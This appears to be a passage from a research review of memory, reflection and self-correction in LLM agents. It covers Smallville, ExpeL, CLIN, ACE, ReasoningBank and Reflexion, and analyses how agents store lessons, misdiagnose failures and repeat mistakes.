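All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. Under TrueSkill's default settings, the full design's three-point lead over the version without reflections means it would win about seven in ten direct comparisons. The paper also reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the best and worst versions. These standard deviations measure the uncertainty of each rating, which shrinks as more people vote, so the figure mainly shows that the order is reliable.

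All the versions without full memory drew on memories the characters had stored while running on the full design. Park and colleagues consider this a conservative comparison, because characters who had never reflected would have behaved differently from the start. The experiment therefore measured how reading reflections affected interview answers, not how reflecting changed the characters' two days in the town.

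The raters judged whether an answer was believable, not whether it was true. They could look up facts in the memory stream, so an obvious contradiction probably made an answer less believable to them, but a plausible guess about someone's tastes might not have. For example, Maria had to suggest a birthday present for Wolfgang. Without reflections, she replied that she didn't know what he liked, although they had often talked. With reflections, she suggested books or software related to mathematical music composition, because that interested him. Park and colleagues present this as a success for reflection, and it may well be one, but they don't show the records behind Wolfgang's interest. Maria's answer would have sounded just as convincing if he had no such interest.

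Many later simulations used the same standard. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed such simulations and found that many studies relied solely on subjective judgements of believability. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) reports that 22 of the 35 papers in that review used believability as their main test. It adds that researchers often treat a convincing character as evidence that the whole simulation is sound, which is a separate question.

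### Errors in Smallville

Park and colleagues checked some simple claims against the memory stream. Of the characters' 453 answers about whether they knew one another, 6 (1.3%) were hallucinated. By the end of the simulation, 8 of the 25 characters knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor and 13 knew about Isabella Rodriguez's Valentine's Day party, and none of them had made this up. These checks show that the characters seldom invented an acquaintance or a piece of news, but not whether their reflections were accurate.

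Some characters embellished what they knew. Isabella correctly remembered that Sam was a candidate, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, evidently because the model's training data included the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Other mistakes came from retrieval. Tom Moreno remembered that he planned to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but wasn't sure there was a party.

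Isabella's interests also changed. While she was planning the party, other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Neither suited her character, but she rarely refused a suggestion. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was "very interested in literature". Park and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, which seemed to make the characters too cooperative. They don't connect the embellishments or Isabella's new interests with reflection.

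### Tests with known answers

Testing whether an inferred belief is accurate requires an independent answer to compare it with, and when an agent simulates a real person, that person can provide the answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a model predict their answers to a national social survey. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.8% of the time when its prompt included the interview and other survey answers. The participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

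Given only a paragraph that the participant had written about themselves, the model was 59.7% accurate, about the same as always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). The characters in Smallville also began with one paragraph each, and that was enough of a starting point for believable behavior. The model in these tests read what people had reported, rather than beliefs that a reflection step had inferred from those reports, so the results provide little evidence about the accuracy of reflections.

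*MemBench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested inferred beliefs more directly. Each of its invented users had a known general preference, such as a taste for certain flavours, but mentioned only particular dishes, films or books in conversation. A memory system then had to identify the general preference in a multiple-choice question. One of the systems was a reimplementation of the Smallville memory, run on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The system took part in a dialogue in half of the tests and only received the user's messages in the other half.

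| Memory system | Short dialogues (120 questions) | Short message lists (60) | Long dialogues (30) | Long message lists (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville design | 74.2% | 88.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Full history, as far as it fits | 73.3% | 88.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Plain retrieval of past messages | 69.2% | 88.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |

On short histories, the Smallville design was about as accurate as showing the model the history. On long histories padded with unrelated news, it answered 10 of 30 and 3 of 15 questions correctly, compared with 25 and 14 for plain retrieval. The paper reports the same percentages for plain retrieval on a separate set of factual questions, which looks like a copying mistake. The percentages are consistent with the number of questions in this test but not in the factual one, so the figures here are probably correct.

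Tan and colleagues suggest that the model's limited input or a forgetting mechanism caused the drop. The retrieval formula may have contributed, since two of its three terms do not depend on the question and can rank recent news above an old remark about food. The test scored only the final answers, so it is unclear whether the system wrote false reflections or failed to retrieve good ones.

Memory systems also scored poorly on a much larger set of questions. In *Connecting the Dots*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled 26,449 questions about 35 long conversations, and human experts checked the answers. The questions concern things that nobody states outright, such as a speaker's beliefs, habits or unspoken limits. The test covered several memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini, but not the Smallville design. Their best scores were 57.8% when choosing one of four answers, where guessing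 would give 25%, and 23.2% when answering in their own words. A system that Lin and colleagues trained for the task reached 66.2% and 32.9%. Newer models might do better, but one of the published errors shows how a system can infer a wrong belief from real evidence. It based its answer on a speaker's apology, although the speaker kept shifting the blame to others across the conversation.

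## Rules that carry over to new tasks

After failing the desk-lamp task, the Reflexion agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there. The note was useful because the simulator put everything back in the same place for the next trial. Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2023) cite this kind of lesson in *CLIN* as one that may be useless, or even harmful, in another room.

A lesson meant for other tasks has to keep only the details that will recur in them. "Lamps are usually on desks" might help in the next house, but "go to desk 1" probably won't. The model has to predict which details will recur, often from a single attempt, and it may never repeat that task to check the prediction.

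The six designs below differ, but in each of them a stored rule is only advice. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that in several such systems, a stored rule or routine is one more input to a model that still decides every step.

### Three early designs

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) built directly on Reflexion. Its agent first practises on training tasks with Reflexion's retries, so it often has a failed and a successful trajectory for the same task. The model then compares these pairs and looks for patterns in groups of successes from different tasks. After each comparison it can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a count of 2. Edits and upvotes raise the count, downvotes lower it, and the program deletes a rule whose count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues instructed the model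 not to mention the trials, so that every rule would be general. On a new task the agent gets one try, with all the rules and the most similar successful trajectories in its input.

The benchmarks supplied the judgments of success or failure. With GPT-4 writing the rules and GPT-3.5 acting on them, the success rate rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. One rule was to consider an object's typical use when searching for it, and the agent then looked for a pan on the stove instead of in the drawers. Another was that the answer might be in something the agent had already read. With this rule, the agent tended to give its best guess where it would otherwise have replied "Unknown". Guessing carries no penalty on HotpotQA, where every question has an answer. A similar rule did harm in Pham and colleagues' experiments, where many tasks called for no answer.

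CLIN restricts each lesson to one of two templates, which state that one thing "is necessary to" another or "does not contribute to" it, with "should" for confident claims and "may" for doubtful ones. The agent does science tasks, such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant, in a text simulation that scores each trial. After a trial, GPT-4 reads the trajectory, the score and the three latest versions of the memory, and writes a new list. Any entry it doesn't write again is lost. Before a new task or environment, the model condenses the lists from its best earlier trials into a more general one. For example, after the agent had boiled water on a stove in one house and with a lighter in another, where the stove was broken, the general list recommended any heat source. When Majumder and colleagues allowed free-form advice instead of the two templates, the average score fell by 6 points.

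The general lists raised first-attempt scores by 13 points on new tasks in a familiar environment and by 4 points on familiar tasks in a new environment. The 4-point gain is an average, and results varied widely by task. Of the 18 tasks in the published breakdown, nine improved and nine got worse. The score on one fruit-growing task rose from 35.9 to 70.8, while the score on a task of finding and moving an object fell from 92.5 to 59.2. Each task had only about nine test environments, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

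*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores routines for using websites, called workflows. Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps, in which the model replaces specifics such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name. The model writes workflows only from successes, which are either human-annotated examples or the agent's own attempts that a model judged successful. New workflows can build on old ones. For example, an agent stored "find a place by its name" for a map site and later used those steps as the first half of "get the zip code of a place".

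Wang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on shopping, forum, software and map sites. GPT-4 with workflows completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without human-written knowledge of the sites. They also tried a version in which a simple program dropped duplicate trajectories and invalid steps and stored the rest almost unchanged, and it completed 35.6%. So the agent benefited from seeing successful attempts on WebArena, but turning them into general routines didn't raise its success rate further.

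The gain from Agent Workflow Memory also depended on the models then in use. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested it with newer models on most of the same tasks. The method raised the success rate by 3.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 0.9 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE

In Dynamic Cheatsheet, a 2025 design by Suzgun and colleagues, the model keeps a single document of strategies and code snippets and rewrites all of it after each task. It can do this without an answer key, using only its own attempts. But the rewriting can destroy useful material. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one rewrite that cut the document from 18,282 tokens to 122.

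Their own design, ACE, avoids full rewrites by keeping a "playbook" of separate bullet points. One model plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its input and indicates which bullets it used.
2. The Reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, writes down the error, its cause and the lesson, and tags the bullets as helpful, harmful or neutral.
3. The Curator compares the lesson with the playbook and writes only what is missing.

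An ordinary program then appends the new bullets, updates the helpful and harmful counts, and removes near-duplicates. If the playbook grows too long, ACE prunes old or little-used entries. The counts depend on tags that a model assigns, and these can be wrong, as they were for the harmful rule in Pham and colleagues' experiments.

The Reflector's instructions include an example of a good lesson. An agent had to add up payments involving its user's roommates. It tried to identify the roommates by searching the payment descriptions for words such as "rent", and got 79 instead of 1,068. The lesson is to look up relationships in the phone's contacts. This should carry over well, because the next user will have different roommates but the same contacts app. The Reflector in this example could see a correct program and the test results, which makes the diagnosis much easier.

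Zhang and colleagues measured how much such help matters on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps. In FiNER, the model labels figures in financial reports using 139 categories, and Formula tests financial calculations. The scores below are for DeepSeek-V3.1, and the AppWorld figures are averages of four success rates.

| Memory | Correct answers available to the writer? | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
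|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, built on training tasks | yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, built on training tasks | no | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, built during the test | yes | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, built during the test | no | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, built during the test | no | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |

The paper's headline AppWorld score of 59.5 came from an agent that started the test with a playbook from the training tasks.

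On AppWorld, ACE lost little when the Reflector had no correct answers, because running the code produces errors and results to learn from. Choosing a label on FiNER produces no such evidence. Without the answers, the playbook from training tasks barely helped there, and the one built during the test lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unreliable feedback can pollute a playbook. The loss isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.1 gained 1.7 points in the same FiNER setting.

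Another experiment tested ACE's tolerance for bad lessons by telling the Reflector to write harmful ones at regular intervals. With one harmful reflection for every five FiNER examples, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% without interference. It fell below the 70.7% baseline, to 66.7%, only when every reflection was harmful. These results are encouraging, but ACE reached the 78.3% score with access to correct answers, so the good lessons that outweighed the bad ones were informed by those answers. A model that grades itself may keep making the same mistake, leaving fewer good lessons to outweigh the bad ones.

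The later paper *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes agents that revise both the playbook and the procedure for building it. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts.

### ReasoningBank

ReasoningBank is a harder test of whether an agent can learn on its own, because the tasks arrive one after another and the agent never finds out whether it got them right. After each task, the same model that did the task reads the trajectory and labels it a success or a failure.

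If the attempt is labeled a success, the model is prompted to explain why it worked, and if it is labeled a failure, to find the cause and a way to prevent it. The model writes at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The items must not include the names of websites or the wording of the task. The program adds the items to the store and never merges or deletes any.

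For a new task, the program finds the most similar earlier task and adds the items saved from it to the agent's instructions. The agent must discuss at each step whether to use them. In one published case, a user of a shopping site asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest order. With a lesson from an earlier task, it checked the full order history and found the right date.

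Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent without memory, with Agent Workflow Memory, and with Synapse, which shows the agent past trajectories. All the memory systems used the same retrieval method and simply added new entries to the store, so they differed only in what they wrote down. The table gives the percentage each agent solved of 684 WebArena tasks and of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks' own checkers scored the results.

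| Benchmark and model | No memory | Trajectories (Synapse) | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| SWE-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 35.4 | – | 38.8 |
| SWE-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 53.4 | – | 57.4 |

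The agents also needed fewer steps, averaging 8.3 instead of 9.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena. According to *Auto-Dreamer*, ReasoningBank's store grows quickly and uses many tokens. Ouyang and colleagues themselves report that total token use rose by only 4.3%, including the tokens used to judge attempts and write lessons, because the shorter runs offset most of the extra text.

In further tests on the 187 shopping tasks, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent succeeded on 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The last increase is a difference of six tasks, so it is weak evidence that learning from failure helps. When the researchers gave failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory, its score fell from 44.4% to 42.2%, perhaps because a failed attempt can provide a useful warning but not a routine worth copying.

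Showing the agent lessons from more earlier tasks lowered its success rate, from 49.7% with one task to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons conflict or add noise.

The six designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the model writes | From which attempts | Who judges them | How entries change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | general rules | successes, and failures paired with successes | the benchmark | edits and votes, with deletion at a count of zero |
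| CLIN | statements of what is or isn't necessary | all | the simulator | a new list after each trial |
| Agent Workflow Memory | routines with placeholders | successes | a model or human annotators | additions only |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | one document of strategies and code | all | the model, or an answer key if there is one | a full rewrite after each task |
| ACE | separate bullet points | all | an answer key, the results of running code, or the model | additions, merging and pruning, with helpful and harmful counts |
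| ReasoningBank | titled strategies | all | the same model | additions only |

Claude Code's folder of notes is a simpler memory of the same general kind. It doesn't select notes by task, so the model sees a rule near the top of the index file whatever the task is. Everyday programming also has no benchmark to show whether the work that led to such a rule succeeded.

### The case for written rules

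The best evidence that these rules work comes from ReasoningBank, which relied only on the agent's grades of its own work. It beat the agent without memory in all five comparisons in the table above, by 3.4 to 8.3 points. The SWE-bench gain of 17 to 23 problems out of 500 would mean little by itself, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because three models from two companies improved on two very different kinds of work.

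Agents also did better with ReasoningBank's written lessons than with the raw trajectories stored by Synapse, by 3.4 to 6.7 points across all five comparisons. Synapse stored only successes, while ReasoningBank also drew lessons from failures, but on the shopping tasks ReasoningBank still scored higher when limited to lessons from successes (46.5%, compared with 40.6% for Synapse).

Whether rules or stored trajectories help more depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL with only its rules and with only its stored trajectories. Rules did better on HotpotQA, by 36% to 31%, and trajectories did better on ALFWorld, by 55% to 50%. Their explanation is that HotpotQA depends on a good general approach to reading and searching, while ALFWorld requires particular sequences of commands, which the agent can copy from an example. The full system, which uses both, did best on each task.

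In ACE's AppWorld tests, a playbook written without access to correct answers raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average by 14.8 points on tasks it hadn't practised on, compared with only 3.6 points from filling the input with worked examples. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 only on AppWorld's normal tasks, where a playbook updated during the test raised its average from 54.2 to 65.8, again without correct answers. Stronger models can therefore still benefit, although few such comparisons exist for the best models of late 2026.

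The WebArena results may overstate how well lessons carry over to new tasks. The benchmark's creators made many of its tasks by filling different details into the same template, so a new task may be almost identical to an earlier one. To control for this, Wang and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory on only one task from each template. Their agent still completed 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 20.5% for a similar agent without workflows.

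ReasoningBank's better evidence on this point comes from Mind2Web, a benchmark with a separate group of tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website. On those tasks, ReasoningBank raised the share of steps that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of whole tasks it completed without a mistake rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%. The lessons do seem to carry over to new kinds of site, but the agent was still far from using them reliably.

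Self-grades were good enough for ReasoningBank, but ACE lost accuracy on FiNER without an answer key. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, so ReasoningBank stored some failures as successes. In simulations, the agent did about equally well with a judge that was 70% to 90% accurate, probably because a web trajectory contains a lot of information that doesn't depend on the judge's verdict. An agent that found the full order history has learned where it is, even if it then misread the date. On FiNER the only thing to learn is which label is right, so if the model gets that wrong, nothing else in the record can correct it.

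### What a wrong rule costs

A wrong diagnosis in Reflexion can spoil only the remaining trials of one task, but a wrong rule in a permanent store can affect every later task that retrieves it. If N tasks follow, a share p of them retrieve the rule, and the rule lowers the chance of success on those tasks by d, the expected number of extra failures is

N × p × d

In a hypothetical example, the program retrieves a bad rule in 5% of 2,000 tasks. The rule lowers the success rate on those 100 tasks by 20 percentage points, which causes 20 additional failures. A good rule that raised the success rate by the same amount would prevent 20 failures, which is why developers want rules that carry over to new tasks.

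After several boiling tasks, CLIN's general memory contained the entry "Activating stove should be necessary to boil a substance". A second entry recommended an oven or fire pit if the first heat source was too weak. The agent then had to boil gallium, a metal that needs an oven or a blast furnace. It found the gallium but kept retrieving the stove entry, and failed. Majumder and colleagues regard this as a retrieval problem, since the better advice was in memory. But the stove entry was also wrong as written, because a stove had been sufficient for the substances the agent had boiled before, not necessary for boiling in general.

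Rules can also carry over details that apply only to the original task. Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with GEPA, a method in which a model improves an agent's instructions by reflecting on its trajectories. The instructions that GEPA produced for AppWorld include advice to label payment requests "I paid for cable bill" when splitting bills between roommates. That label was presumably right for the training task, but an agent that follows the advice will also put it on a request for the electricity bill. The instructions still raised the average score from 42.4 to 46.4, so a developer who looked only at the average would have had no reason to search for the mistake.

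A harmful general rule is harder to notice than a bad reflection. If a Reflexion agent follows its own advice and fails the same task again, the advice is an obvious possible cause. When a general rule does harm, the failures are spread over different tasks, each of which could have failed for many other reasons. ExpeL uses votes and ACE uses counts to try to collect this scattered evidence. ReasoningBank has no equivalent, so a bad item stays in the store permanently.

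A bad lesson can also lead to others. Zhao and colleagues gave ExpeL's rule-writing model the reflections from the practice stage, each of which diagnosed a failure, in addition to the trajectories. Success on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, barely above the 28% scored by an agent that had learned nothing. The researchers suspect that hallucinations in some of the reflections misled the model as it wrote the rules. The model had written each reflection for a single task, where a mistake could spoil only a few retries.

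## Lessons that name the wrong cause

To draw a lesson from a failure, an agent must diagnose what went wrong, and researchers have doubted since 2023 that language models can reliably find their own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published that October, reported tests in which models reviewed their answers without outside information. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, two rounds of review lowered GPT-4's score from 49% to 43%. When it revised only the answers that were wrong according to the answer key, its score rose to 59%.

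Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on up to three benchmarks, 82 combinations in all. Revising without new evidence lowered accuracy in 39 of them: 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Zhang shows that the effect depends on how good the first answers are:

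change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here a is the initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on the maths problems. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would lose about 14 points.

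Review helps most when the model can check its own answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logical formulas and asked for true or false values that would satisfy them. Such values can be hard to find, but they can be checked by substitution. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, and its score went from 35.0% to 34.5%. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, lists reliable outside feedback and large-scale training as other conditions for success.

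The title of the 2023 paper is therefore too broad for today's models. But an agent's diagnosis is usually harder to check than a logical formula. For example, the office agent that blames brackets for a failed upload cannot discover the size limit by rereading its log.

### The credit problem

Li (2025) divides self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Binary feedback handles detection when the verdict is right, and locating the error may then be a bigger obstacle than correcting it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that models struggled to find mistakes even in clear-cut cases, but did better on all five reasoning tasks when given the mistake's location.

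Locating the error is particularly hard for an agent because the verdict comes after the last step and applies to the whole attempt. The agent has to work out which steps caused the result, which is called the credit problem. A bare "failure" carries at most one bit of information, but identifying the faulty step among 32 equally likely steps takes five. The rest has to come from the trajectory, and if the trajectory fits several explanations, the model has to guess.

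The model may also have to explain a failure in which no step was wrong, for example because a website was down. In a trace from Ozer and colleagues, exact matching rejected a right answer because the agent wrote "Stone Brewing Co." instead of "Stone Brewing". In the fifth trial, the agent was still searching for lists of breweries and ran out of time.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

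t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Z is 1 if a trajectory fails and 0 if it succeeds. τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory τ with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, give an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent made the decisive error by overlooking that film and counting the one below it instead. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. A lesson such as "find a more reliable ranking" would misplace the error at step 12, where nothing went wrong.

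Even people find this difficult. Three experts labelled the decisive errors in 184 logs from teams of agents, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The best automated method in 2025 found the right step 14.2% of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on logs from the same collection:

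| Model | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the differences between models on long logs amount to only a few cases. It is clearer that these models usually blame the wrong step in a long log. Deng and colleagues built a system that traces how each step uses the results of earlier ones. It found the exact step at fault in 52.7% of all 184 logs, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

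Models do much better on logs in which researchers have planted a mistake. GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once, found the step in 69.7% of those logs, compared with 17.9% of the natural failures. Planted mistakes may be easier to notice, and many of the logs containing them are shorter.

All these tests are stricter than a lesson requires, since an answer that is one step off can still lead to good advice. They may also be easier than self-diagnosis, because the models read logs from other systems, while an agent reflecting on its trajectory reads many of its own thoughts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment with wrong claims in maths and logic problems. Models explicitly corrected the same claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory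 than when it appeared as their own thought.

### The same fault on the second attempt

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested reflection on a task with many possible answers. Eight models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and the models weren't allowed to copy published questions. Other models graded the results. The model that wrote the questions then explained its failures, wrote itself advice and replaced the failed questions.

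The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. The models replaced only failed questions, so the score couldn't fall, and the rise doesn't show that the explanations were correct. Retrying without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, which explained the failure, did better overall, but its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

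Of the 567 retries that failed again, 484 (85.4%) had the same kind of fault as before. Many of these matches would be expected by chance, because a few kinds of fault were very common. If each failed retry had drawn its fault at random from the observed mix, 74.7% would still have matched. Accurate diagnoses should have brought the match rate below that level, but it was about 11 points higher. For example, o4-mini chose a famous puzzle about lily pads and wrote that it wasn't part of the test, although it is. On the retry, it chose the same puzzle and gave the same justification.

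The graders agreed only moderately with human judges, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results match the repeated misconceptions that Ozer and colleagues saw in Reflexion.

### Memory confabulation

Dixit and colleagues searched Reflexion's public logs for wrong diagnoses that were never corrected. In the logs, an agent running on GPT-3.5 attempts 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, with up to 15 trials per task. On 50 of these tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection.

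They use "memory confabulation" to mean a false account of the task or the failure that the agent stores and keeps acting on, even though the agent gets the correct task from the simulator at the start of every trial. The word comes from psychology, where it describes people who mistake something their own mind produced for something they observed. To measure it, they count a reflection as confabulated if it doesn't mention the object the task is about.

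They also calculate a Reflection Repetition Rate:

RRR = (reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when at least half of the reflections after the first are near-copies of an earlier one. A program compares the characters of two reflections and counts them as near-copies if their similarity is at least 0.85. For example, if an agent writes five reflections, and the third nearly copies the second and the fifth nearly copies the first, then two of the four later reflections are repeats. The rate is 0.5, so the memory counts as frozen.

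By this measure, the memory was frozen in 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks, and according to the paper, none of them mentions the right object. In the most extreme case, the task was to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, but the agent apparently pursued the wrong task for 14 trials, and all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

Dixit and colleagues then tested whether the reflections caused the failures. They ran the 16 tasks again with GPT-3.5 and wiped the memory before every trial. The agent almost immediately solved two tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, which had taken it seven and eight trials with memory. It failed the other 14 tasks in all ten trials. The researchers conclude that memory hurt performance on two tasks, and that the other 14 were too hard for the model with or without it.

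### Problems with the figures

The test for confabulation is a poor measure of false belief. "I should have opened the drawers before searching the shelves" doesn't name an object, but it may be correct. The reflection on the mug and the desk lamp names both objects but is wrong about the cause. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection can pass their test and still misdiagnose the failure.

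The repetition rate has a similar weakness. A plan to search cabinet 2 instead of cabinet 1 may count as a near-copy, even though the agent needs that kind of change, while the same wrong diagnosis in new words counts as original. Dixit and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.81) between the repetition rate and the number of trials before success, but the formula itself produces some of that correlation. An agent that succeeds after one failure has written only one reflection, so it has nothing to repeat. After each further failure, the new reflection has more earlier ones it could resemble.

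The claim that standard Reflexion solved none of the 16 tasks has a more serious problem. The same table lists how many trials each task took to solve, from 2 to 14. The paper explains that none was solved within the ten trials allowed in the new experiments, but 12 of the 16 listed numbers are below ten.

The numbers add up to 121, which matches the number of reflections. Reflexion writes one reflection after each failure, so the totals should match if each number is how many times the agent failed a task before solving it. An agent that failed all 15 trials of a task would have written at least 14 reflections, and only the tomato case has that many. The original agent therefore seems to have solved at least 15 of the 16 tasks, 12 of them within ten trials.

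If so, the causal test suggests that the supposedly harmful memory helped, since the agent solved 12 tasks within ten trials with it and two without it. The comparison may not be fair, however, because the figures for standard Reflexion come from the old logs and the others from new runs, and the version of GPT-3.5 may have changed in between. A sound test would run both agents again several times under the same conditions.

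The apparent successes also raise doubts about the 0 of 121. In one task, the reflections reportedly replaced both the object and its destination, yet the agent seems to have finished that task after six failures. The agent may have ignored its notes, or the researchers may have compared the notes with the wrong tasks. They took the target objects from the names of the simulator's game files, and they don't report checking those names against the task statements in the logs. If the numbering didn't match, the reflections about a tomato could have been written for a task that did involve a tomato. Comparing the file names with the task statements in the 16 logs would show whether the notes were matched to the wrong tasks.

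The share of frozen memories doesn't depend on these labels, so the finding that the agent often repeated itself stands. Ozer and colleagues describe a separate case in which an agent invented a task in its reflection. The programming problem, called "double_the_difference", required the program to add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote in its reflection that the program should double the difference between the elements, presumably a guess from the name. It then rewrote the whole program to do that.

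Dixit and colleagues also ran standard Reflexion with GPT-4o-mini on the 16 tasks. All 142 of its reflections named the right object, but the model solved only two tasks, the same number as GPT-3.5 without memory. In one task it wrote its reflections as numbered lists and then entered lines of planning text as commands, and the simulator returned "Nothing happens" for nine trials in a row. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so the experiment can't show how often a current model would invent a task.

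### More detailed feedback

Dixit and colleagues blame binary feedback for the wrong diagnoses. To fix this, they use a program that reads the failed trajectory and extracts every action that produced "Nothing happens", along with actions the agent kept repeating. The program inserts this list and the task statement into the reflection prompt. In that prompt, they instruct the model to explain the listed failures without inventing its own interpretation and to name the exact objects. They also tried a simpler prompt that made the model quote the failed step before giving a cause and a plan.

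| Version | Tasks solved, of 16 | Reflections that name the object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Reflexion, old logs | 0 as reported, probably 12 within ten trials | 0 of 121 as reported | 0.64 |
| Memory wiped | 2 | – | – |
| Model quotes the failed step | 2 | – | – |
| Program extracts the failures | 3 | 134 of 156 (86%) | 0.10 |
| Standard Reflexion, GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 142 of 142 | 0.53 |

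Extracting the failures made the reflections less repetitive. The rise in named objects is less impressive because the prompt contained the task and asked for exact names. The agent solved only one more task than it did without any memory, which could be luck.

A version for programming extracted the failing test and the type of error. It didn't help on the four HumanEval problems where the agent had been repeating itself. The agent solved two before the change and two after. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems at the first attempt and wrote no reflections for them. The rate rose on the other two, from 0.50 to 0.75 on one and from 0.50 to 1.00 on the other.

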